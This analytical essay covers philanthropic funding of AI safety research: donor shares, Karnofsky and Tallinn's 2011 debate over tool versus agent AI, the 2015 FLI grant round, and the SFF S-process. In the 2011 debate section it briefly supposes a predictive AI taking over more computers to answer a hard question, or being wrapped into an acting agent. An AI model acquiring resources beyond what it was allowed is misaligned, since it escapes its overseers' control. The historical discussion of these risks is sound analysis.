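Older estimates depend heavily on how the funding is defined. For 2024, Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million for technical AI safety research, while Longterm Wiki, drawing on an outside overview, gives $63.6 million for the same funder and year. Coefficient's later figure of $168 million also includes security and building up the field, which probably explains most of the difference.

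Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If other donors also supplied a fifth of the money for AI safety, the couple provided between 55% and 60% of the field's philanthropic funding.

Tallinn's share is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that he funded the $34.92 million round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money went to AI, based on assigning each of the 89 recipients to one or two causes after checking their websites. That is about $30 million, or 6% of the field's philanthropic funding. Tallinn also gives outside the fund. If he gave as much in 2025 as in 2024, and nearly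 all of it went to AI safety, his share would be closer to 10%.

The fund is also becoming less separate from Moskovitz, the field's largest patron. It expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but the total came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz joining Tallinn as a funder. Based on the individual grants, Moskovitz gave about $29 million, or nearly half.

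A long list of supporters can make an organisation look less dependent on a single donor than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both now distribute Moskovitz's money. In the fund's 2026 round, FAR.AI was to get $771,000 from Moskovitz and at most $104,000 from Tallinn. But the fund has its own assessors, so an applicant whom Coefficient rejects can still get a second opinion there.

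When one funder dominates a field, its internal problems affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy later admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. It had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, had been disappointed by the results of earlier grants, and had not adjusted quickly enough as better AI models made new experiments possible. If there had been several funders of similar size, others might have made up for its hiring trouble.

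The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it striking that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Recent public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

Estimates of what governments and AI companies spend are much less reliable, and the bulletin covers neither. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That was a large sum for the field at the time, but Coefficient committed well over twice as much in 2025 alone. Berger told Smith that government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff.

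Companies may well spend more on safety research than governments do, but they rarely report it separately from their other research. Safety work can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, since customers also want models that follow instructions. The leading companies could plausibly employ 300 safety researchers between them, and if each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $300 million, nearly as much as Coefficient committed in 2025.

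Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety must therefore be well below 70%. But companies spend their safety budgets mainly on their own staff, and independent organisations can't count on getting any of that money. Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding is therefore what matters to most researchers outside companies and governments.

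## What a founder's name and advice added

The Singularity Institute could also name a successful founder among its donors when strangers asked why they should take it seriously. The best record of this is from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who examined the institute in 2011 and published his notes, along with a long argument he had with Jaan Tallinn.

### How Tallinn became a supporter

Tallinn sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, and then looked for something new to do. In 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading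 them, then emailed Yudkowsky to offer his help, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. They talked for four hours at a café in Millbrae, California, and Tallinn then wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

According to the magazine, the meeting took place in about 2009. So the cheque came before the matching offer of December 2010 and the founding of DeepMind, and was probably Tallinn's first gift to AI safety research.

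Tallinn read the arguments and looked for mistakes in them before giving money. The institute's staff said he also spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal, and found nobody. He does not seem to have become involved because of another patron's name.

### Karnofsky asks for evidence

By June 2010, when GiveWell published his early impressions, Karnofsky already believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010).

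In February 2011 Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he saw little in its record he would call "impressive", meaning something many people had tried to do and few had managed. He had in mind patents, commercial products and publications, and he doubted the relevance of the institute's publications, which were in philosophy. Because he knew so little about AI, he put little weight on his own opinion of the arguments and looked instead at how better-informed people behaved. Most of them ignored the institute. Well-known people spoke at its conference, but few had endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

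The staff answered that their two most impressive supporters were probably Thiel and Tallinn, and described Tallinn's search for a rebuttal. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support, which evidently hadn't convinced him. He had not heard of Tallinn's, and said that talking to Tallinn "might push me toward changing my mind."

This was a reasonable method. Someone who can't judge technical work can look for a person who can, and Tallinn was an experienced programmer who took no salary from the institute. But the method works only if that person has examined the work.

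### The call with Tallinn

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together and released it with their later emails under the heading *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of its research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build more tools, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He also said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

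Later in the call, Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate the team because he saw few technical credentials. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He also passed on an endorsement from Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that Yudkowsky was right.

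Tallinn had therefore vouched for the people and for the importance of the problem. Karnofsky already accepted that the problem was important, but he lacked a qualified opinion on the research, which Tallinn couldn't give him.

Most of the call was about whether the research could be useful. Karnofsky compared the research to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He expected people to build powerful specialised AI programs long before AGI and use them to understand intelligence far better than anyone did in 2011, which would make the institute's work obsolete. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this comparison assumed too much. He said the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. In his view, there might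 be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

### Six weeks of emails

Karnofsky and Tallinn continued their discussion by email until 24 June, mostly about a hypothetical program that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". Given a fixed body of data, the program would predict the outcome of every action open to its user, score each outcome by how well it matched what the user wanted, and display the action with the highest score. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action, whereas Karnofsky's program would leave that to the user, just as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

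Karnofsky argued that AGI in this form would need no goals of its own, so nobody would need a theory of how to make its goals friendly. A greedy or malicious user could still do terrible things with it, but such a user would be unlikely to consult research on friendliness first.

Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for proposing a scenario that he "hadn't even considered". His days of looking for a rebuttal had apparently not turned up the objection that Karnofsky came to regard as one of the most important. He soon had several answers, however:

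- Anyone could turn the program into an agent by adding a simple loop that repeatedly asked it for the best next action and then performed it.
- Owners of rival programs would be under pressure to do this, because waiting for a human to respond would slow them down.
- The prediction step might itself have harmful side effects, for instance if the program took over more computers to answer a very hard question.
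- Developers would probably use an early version to help write the next one, which could start the process of self-improvement that the institute feared.

Karnofsky thought that people wouldn't let such a program act until they were very confident that it was safe. He also doubted that it could easily improve itself, because the human ability to predict evolved over millions of years of trial and error, which a program would not have. And he didn't see why the prediction step would be dangerous, since a person can imagine the results of an action without performing it.

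Tallinn and Karnofsky ended by disagreeing about which of them was assuming too much. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as a belief that the first AGI would almost certainly be of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind. He put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't quite his view. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would overtake the institute's work, or that the whole way of thinking about the problem was wrong. He believed the institute's own case required a long series of doubtful assumptions. Neither changed his mind about the value of the institute's research.

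Tallinn was closer to the truth about agents. Language model developers first released programs that answered questions, then connected them to other software so they could act with little supervision. Amodei's doubts have also held up fairly well. Developers today shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing out its goals as a formula that someone could prove friendly.

Karnofsky said during the exchange that changing his mind would take either a persuasive argument on the substance or "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I."

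### The 2012 essay

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. A year earlier he had given his own objections little weight. After many discussions with the institute's supporters, he thought the objections were highly relevant and that nobody had answered them.

He made three main objections. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute built an AI it believed to be friendly, because its designers would be risking the world on an untested theory. He thought the institute had ignored the option of building tools instead of agents, and might therefore be making AI more dangerous. Its plans also seemed to depend on a sudden leap in AI, whereas he expected specialised programs to spread gradually. He advised donors who cared about the cause to save their money for later, and argued that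 withholding it would probably serve the institute's own mission better than giving it.

The institute's supporters had also pointed Karnofsky to endorsements from Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement in which either man agreed with its specific views. After watching both speak at its conferences, he suspected they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while the institute expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought the two men might be supporting the institute because they liked its conference or wanted to encourage ambitious technology. Clear statements from them would have shifted his views only "somewhat".

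Thiel's support thus turned out to be weaker evidence than it first appeared. A large donation doesn't show which of a charity's activities the donor values, or whether the donor accepts the charity's reasoning. Tallinn was less famous, but he had spent weeks defending the institute's reasoning in writing.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, largely conceded the point about endorsements. He wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that, to his knowledge, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get any. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed work by researchers associated with the institute. This was a better answer than Thiel's name, because experts in AI wrote the textbook.

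Karnofsky thanked several people for comments on his draft, including Amodei and Cari Tuna. Tuna, who later became one of the field's most important patrons, had therefore read a detailed case against its oldest organisation before she gave the field any known support.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky eventually came to share the concern about AI risk. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained it more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

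He had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that they ignored the institute because they had strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

The biggest change came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and co-author of the textbook that Muehlhauser had mentioned, agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no researcher make the argument about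 tools that he had made. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015 then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He also had technical reasons. He had learned more about deep learning, in which large networks pick up patterns from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning made him think it quite possible that agents would be easier to build than tools. Both methods made it hard to see how a program reached its decisions, which weakened his hope that people could simply inspect a tool's reasoning.

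*Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a discussion that January between Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders. Karnofsky cited it as one reason he stopped thinking that people at MIRI relied on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. People there generally argued that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

He seems to have been moved mainly by how experts reacted to an argument he already knew, which had changed little between 2011 and 2014. What mattered most to him, more than the book's famous supporters, was that well-qualified critics had a good opportunity to refute it and, in his opinion, failed to.

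Karnofsky did not mention Thiel or Tallinn among his reasons. He mentioned Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute as a source of doubt, since it might mean the field no longer needed more money.

The patrons still helped to persuade Karnofsky indirectly. James Martin had paid to start the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, and Tallinn had co-founded the organisation that held the 2015 conference. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and other public figures praised it too. By helping experts to write and meet, patrons probably did more to change Karnofsky's mind than Tallinn did by vouching for the institute's staff.

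The change had large consequences because Karnofsky was helping to direct spending at Open Philanthropy, which soon began to fund the field. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), so both sceptics on the 2011 call ended up at a company that builds advanced AI.

### Introductions

The Singularity Summit, which ran from 2006 to 2012, was the institute's main way of meeting influential people. Muehlhauser credited it with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and joined the board, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the Singularity. Karnofsky also attended, and Tallinn suggested they meet in person at the 2011 event in New York.

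The Summit's most consequential introduction came in 2010, when Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding DeepMind, used the event to reach Thiel. He became one of their first investors. The institute hoped the conference would spread its ideas about the dangers of AI, but the conference also helped one of the leading efforts to build AGI get funding.

Tallinn relied mainly on his own reputation to make introductions. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. In 2012 they founded CSER in Cambridge with Martin Rees. According to Tallinn, Price had heard such arguments many times before, but began to take them seriously because someone known for practical work in software did.

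Price also recalled taking Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Their gratitude for Skype got him a friendlier hearing than an unknown programmer would have received, though it had no bearing on whether he was right about AI. Tallinn used this advantage deliberately. He has said that he attached his reputation to arguments he believed were true but that people would not otherwise have taken seriously.

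### What advisers, co-founders and directors can do

Unlike directors, advisers have no vote. The title of co-founder describes something a person did, and gives no formal power unless the founder also sits on the board. Staff may still listen closely to a founder, especially one who might donate again.

| Patron | Organisation | Role | Formal power | Known effect on a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
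| Thiel | Singularity Institute | Listed adviser | None | None known |
| Tallinn | CSER | Co-founder | None from the title, since the University of Cambridge governs the centre | Helped persuade Price to start it |
| Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Co-founder and director | One vote on the board | None known, apart from helping to found it |
| Tallinn | Center for AI Safety | Director | One vote on the board | None known |
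| Musk | CSER | Listed adviser | None | None known |

The Singularity Institute appears to have made little use of its advisers. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the institute's executive director recalled phoning them after he took over. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He didn't say which ones. Thiel had been on the list of advisers since early 2006, but he may have been an exception.

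A theft in 2009 shows why the difference between advisers and directors matters. Two former employees took $118,803, more than a fifth of the institute's $541,080 budget for that year. The directors were ultimately responsible for watching the accounts. Thiel had no such duty as an adviser, so a donor reassured by his name on the list would have been wrong to think he was checking how the institute handled its money. By July 2012 the institute had won judgments against both people but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

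Tallinn gave CSER close to $200,000 at the start. He told Popular Science that the centre's work on climate change and other familiar threats served as "gateway drugs" that would lead people to worry about AI. Its broad agenda therefore suited him, but he may not have been responsible for it, since Price and Rees had their own interests and the centre had to be acceptable to a university.

CSER also had famous advisers. Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion* reported that Bostrom had joined the physicist Stephen Hawking as an adviser, and the centre listed Musk too. Such a list can reassure academics and attract journalists even if nobody on it attends meetings. There is no known case of Musk's advice changing the centre's plans.

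Tallinn's board seats at the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group in San Francisco, gave him more power than an adviser has. A director who does the job properly takes part in decisions about money and leadership. Boards rarely publish how their members vote, so the lack of a known example of his influence means less than it would for an adviser.

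There are few known cases of a patron's advice changing a decision. Tallinn helped to convince Price, and McCaleb's conversation with MIRI about accepting XRP led to his own donation. It is less clear that Tallinn's wish for the Singularity Institute to build tools had an effect. The institute moved towards research after 2012, but Muehlhauser attributed its earlier emphasis on publicity to a shortage of money and interested researchers. If that is right, Tallinn's donations probably contributed more to the change than his opinion did.

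Karnofsky, who had advised people not to give to the institute, may have influenced it more than its listed advisers did. Muehlhauser agreed with many of his complaints about how the institute had been run, though he said he was already working on the problems before Karnofsky's essay appeared. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that MIRI had since dealt with some of them.

### Whether business success is evidence of good judgement about AI

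In 2012 Karnofsky made a case for trusting successful people, writing that the best evidence of someone's general rationality would be impressive achievements, such as a successful business, a major prize or accumulated wealth and power. Founders have to act on their beliefs, and they lose money if they are wrong. Those who succeed have often noticed something most people missed, and the Singularity Institute was asking its donors to do the same.

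Tallinn's experience as a programmer was also useful. He expected developers to use an unfinished AI to help build the next version, partly because he knew how software projects work. He has also said that programming taught him to notice when an argument relies on loose metaphors, and to expect his own confident predictions to fail. His emails to Karnofsky offer some evidence of this, since he defined his terms, gave probabilities and withdrew points when Karnofsky showed him that he had misunderstood.

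A founder's success is a noisy measure of judgement. Muehlhauser pointed out that rationality only weakly predicts success in life. If so, wealth is also weak evidence of rationality. Luck and timing help decide which companies survive, and the public rarely hears from equally sensible founders whose companies failed.

A founder's skills may not transfer either. A software company can release a feature and find out within weeks whether customers like it. In 2011 nobody could run a similar test on a prediction about superhuman AI, so practice at learning from quick results was of limited use.

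By 2016 Karnofsky had largely abandoned his earlier position. He had come to think that accomplished people were often too busy to think carefully about subjects like AI risk, or had developed habits of thought that suited only their main work. He applied this to successful AI researchers as well as to people in business. He now gave more weight to how long and carefully someone had thought about such questions.

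By that standard, Tallinn was a much better witness than Thiel, since he had read Yudkowsky for most of a year and could defend the argument against a determined critic. But he had learned most of the argument from Yudkowsky, so his agreement was not independent confirmation.

The founders also disagreed with one another. Thiel wanted technology to move faster while Tallinn feared where it was heading, and McCaleb went from funding MIRI to building AGI himself. All three had been very successful in business, so an outsider can't use that success to decide which of them to believe about AI.

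## How patrons' money was divided among researchers

A patron can choose research projects alone or delegate some of the choices. Patrons of AI safety research have mostly used four methods: direct gifts, open calls for proposals, foundations with their own staff, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process.

### Direct gifts

Thiel, Tallinn and McCaleb all gave money directly to the Singularity Institute or MIRI. Either the patron or the recipient can propose such a gift, though Tallinn and McCaleb both made the first approach. The patron alone decides whether to give. The public learns only what the patron and the recipient decide to announce.

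Direct gifts are quick and take up little of the recipient's time, but patrons can only give to groups they have heard of. Funders with more elaborate methods still make similar gifts. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without requiring applications.

### The open call of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The same month it issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signers included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), this agreement among experts moved Elon Musk to commit $10 million.

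The institute planned to spend about $6 million of this on a first round of grants, and invited proposals for research projects and for new centres working on policy and forecasting. AI experts reviewed the first applications, and the institute asked the most promising applicants for a second proposal. A review panel met in late June to choose the recipients.

Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 won funding, or about one in eight. On 1 July the institute announced that it would give the winners about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. It kept $4 million of Musk's money for the areas that later looked most promising.

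The winning projects covered computer science, law, policy and economics. Three aimed to have AI systems learn what people want by observing human behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed to make them detect situations they weren't prepared for. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other winners studied AI's economic effects and human control of weapons, and one grant paid for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

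Most of the earlier patrons' money had gone to a few small organisations that were already worried about AI. Musk's money also went to established academics. Dietterich was president of the main association of AI researchers, Veloso was a past president, and another winner, Francesca Rossi, was president of the field's main international conference.

Musk set the amount and the conditions, but nothing suggests that he judged proposals himself. The institute published a list of the winners with summaries of their projects but kept the rejected proposals confidential.

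### Open Philanthropy's staff

Open Philanthropy's staff found projects, investigated them and wrote recommendations for its donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to approve. Its contribution to the 2015 round was one of its first AI safety grants, and it described the process in unusual detail.

Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its staff also talked to applicants, academics and people already working on AI safety about how the round was going. At the panel meeting in June, they concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to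 fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

A condition on Musk's gift made it harder to use all of his money. The institute could spend only $2 million of it on grants in each of three years. If the winners needed $2 million in the first year, but a quarter of that was for one-year projects, the remaining projects would need $1.5 million in each of the next two years, and $1 million of the $6 million would go unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for short projects without this problem. Its staff also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

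Open Philanthropy thought the extra projects would very likely not have been funded in this round otherwise, though it expected that some would have found money elsewhere. It also wanted the round to succeed because this was the field's first formal call for proposals, and talented academics who applied and came away discouraged might not work on AI safety again.

The application process discouraged some researchers. The institute limited overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs, to 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether they had to negotiate this with their universities. Finalists heard that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. A grant of that size was a small reward for a leading laboratory to seek through a long application, and some groups with strong proposals withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was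 one reason the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, which was already among the most important areas of AI research.

Its staff also noticed a conflict of interest. The institute was helping them assess the applications while asking them for money, so it had a reason to make the applications look good. When the staff read the first-round proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's figures had led them to expect. A patron who decided after a conversation, without reading the proposals, would probably have missed the difference.

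Open Philanthropy's staff also had conflicts of interest. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) lists many personal ties between the staff and people involved in the grant round. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the round, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to add money. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a research analyst at GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. The field was so small that anyone qualified to judge the work was likely to know the applicants. The review panel limited the effect of these ties because it rated the proposals, while Open Philanthropy mainly decided how far down the panel's ranking to fund.

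Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied the money. In *Future of Life Institute*, Good Ventures dates the award to August 2015, the month after the institute announced the winners. Open Philanthropy said it recommended the grant. There is no sign that either donor changed the recommendation, and donors who hire specialists probably seldom overrule them.

Staff can make much larger grants when they have the donors' confidence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports Redwood Research, a safety research group, with a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). This is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its recipients combined in its 2025 round.

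### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has helped direct about $150 million, mostly Tallinn's, to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The fund allocates money through the S-process, which Tallinn designed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The "S" stands for "simulation" because a computer program simulates what would happen if Tallinn let different people spend his money.

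A round has six main steps:

1. Organisations apply, and the fund and its patron invite a group of recommenders to assess them.
2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve that gives the value of each further dollar. The curve slopes downwards, because an organisation usually spends its first $100,000 on something more useful than its tenth.
3. The recommenders meet, argue about the applicants and revise their curves.
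4. The patron draws similar curves for the recommenders, giving the value of letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The program takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. At each turn it gives a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 version, to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, after counting what everyone has already given.
6. The patron makes final adjustments and decides which grants to pay.

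The fund publishes the grants and names the recommenders who consent. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and other recommenders' anonymity.

### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $300,000 to divide among a laboratory, a policy group and a mathematician working alone. The patron trusts Anna and Ben equally, so each directs $150,000. For simplicity, they give money in blocks of $50,000, and no applicant can use more than three blocks. The table shows how much Anna and Ben value each block.

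| Recommender | Applicant | First block | Second block | Third block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Anna | Policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Anna | Mathematician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Laboratory | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | Policy group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | Mathematician | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | Laboratory | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | Policy group | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Average | Mathematician | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |

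If Anna goes first, the turns run as follows:

1. Anna gives a block to the laboratory, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives one to the mathematician, at 7.
3. Anna values a second block for the laboratory at 8, so she chooses the policy group, at 9.
4. Ben gives the mathematician a second block, at 6.
5. Anna gives the laboratory its second block, at 8.
6. Ben values a third block for the mathematician at only 2 and a third for the laboratory at 3, so he gives the policy group its second block, at 4.

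Each applicant gets $100,000. If the program used the average scores instead, the laboratory and the policy group would get $150,000 each and the mathematician would get nothing, because even the mathematician's first block scores lower than the policy group's third. Ben's enthusiasm is enough to get the mathematician funded even though Anna sees no value in the work.

By average score, the six blocks that the S-process funds have a total value of 33.5, slightly less than the 35.5 for the six highest-scoring blocks. The patron accepts this loss for the chance that Ben has seen something Anna missed. This makes most sense in a young field, where even experts can't tell which ideas will work and a successful one could be worth far more than it cost.

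Taking turns also removes one reason to exaggerate. If Ben doubled all his numbers, the S-process would give the same result, because the program compares his numbers only with each other. With simple averages, doubling his numbers would get the mathematician at least $50,000.

Even if the patron thought less of Ben than of Anna, the mathematician would lose money only if Ben's share fell below $100,000. If Anna directed $200,000 and Ben $100,000, Ben would still spend his whole share on the mathematician.

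This method has a serious weakness if Ben's favourite is dangerous, because Anna's score of 0 has the same effect whether she considers the work useless or harmful. She can try to persuade Ben, and the patron can refuse to pay. In 2025 recommenders could also publicly disown a grant, but this did not block it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was to receive $667,000 even though at least two recommenders had disowned the grant.

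The curves can also reward applicants for asking for more. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10, draws a straight line down to 0 at the most the applicant could use, and stops giving when the value reaches 5. An applicant that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it convinces the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its best idea is no better. A recommender who notices this can correct for it by bending the curve.

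### Regranting

In regranting, a patron lets chosen people or organisations decide where some of the money goes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded such a programme in 2022, before the exchange collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives its regranters budgets for "speculation grants", which they can approve before the S-process finishes. By February 2025, about 40 regranters shared around $20 million of Tallinn's money, up from an initial $4 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

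A single regranter can approve a grant in as little as a week. The fund later subtracts this money from the amount recommended by the recommenders in the S-process. If they recommend less than the recipient has already received, the recipient keeps the difference. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 early in the 2025 round, and the recommenders later recommended $289,000.

Regranters distribute money that is not their own, and their future budgets depend on how the S-process values their early grants. In the fund's example, a regranter with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an institute. Recommenders in the next round judge that this grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best opportunity. If Tallinn has decided to return three times the total value of all such grants, the regranter receives $99,000 on top of the remaining $150,000, for a new budget of $249,000.

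The arrangement rewards people who find good projects early, but the next recommenders decide which projects count as good. A regranter who backs a project those recommenders don't understand will probably lose budget, even if the project later succeeds. The fund allows such choices, but a regranter who makes them often will run out of money to grant.

These early grants also largely determine which applications recommenders evaluate. An applicant needs one to be sure of a place in the S-process, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add others but rarely do. An unusual project therefore usually needs a regranter's support before a recommender will consider it.

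Some regranters lead organisations that the fund supports, including Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI and Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides websites and meeting space for people in the field. MIRI was to receive $1.6 million in 2025, and Lightcone $1.3 million. At least in the 2021 version of the S-process, recommenders could not fund applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest. Such a rule stops recommenders from funding their own organisations, but they can still favour friends or ideas they agree with.

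### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six were in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with AI concentrating authority in a few hands, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to help people with little power. All twelve could evaluate applications from any track. The program also added a simulated recommender that used the average of their curves.

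The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports total recommendations of $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

| Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Average per recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track (6) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
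| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average | None | $3.58 million | Not applicable |

The average Freedom Track recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness Track recommender. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom Track recommenders more, or those recommenders may have found more projects they wanted to fund.

The three Freedom Track recommenders supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 grant, which shows how much a few supporters can matter. The Main Track may have supplied so little partly because two of its six recommenders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI and presumably couldn't fund it. The simulated average recommender gave MIRI nothing, but MIRI's average score wasn't necessarily low, because other recommenders may already have given it most of the money it could use well.

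FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender, which suggests that many recommenders thought well of it but few ranked it first. The simulated recommender therefore helped applicants with broad support, who might receive little under a system based only on individual enthusiasm.

Competition for the fund's money had grown sharply since its early years. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) encouraged people to apply because the fund had accepted a relatively high share of applicants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications as a recommender in 2021. He found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 there were even more good applicants, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support.

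In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn wrote that "SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested". He gave this as his reason for experimenting with matching pledges, which he hoped would lead applicants to raise money more widely. About $9.7 million (28%) of the 2025 recommendations depended on recipients finding other donors.

Applicants chose their own matching rates. MIRI could claim up to $1,392,000, at a rate of one dollar for each dollar it raised from outside. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to claim $696,000.

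The program gave higher scores to applicants who accepted matching pledges, because it counted the good that the outside donations would do. This makes sense if the pledge brings in new donations. But if an applicant was going to raise the money anyway, the higher score rewarded the applicant for donations that Tallinn's pledge hadn't caused.

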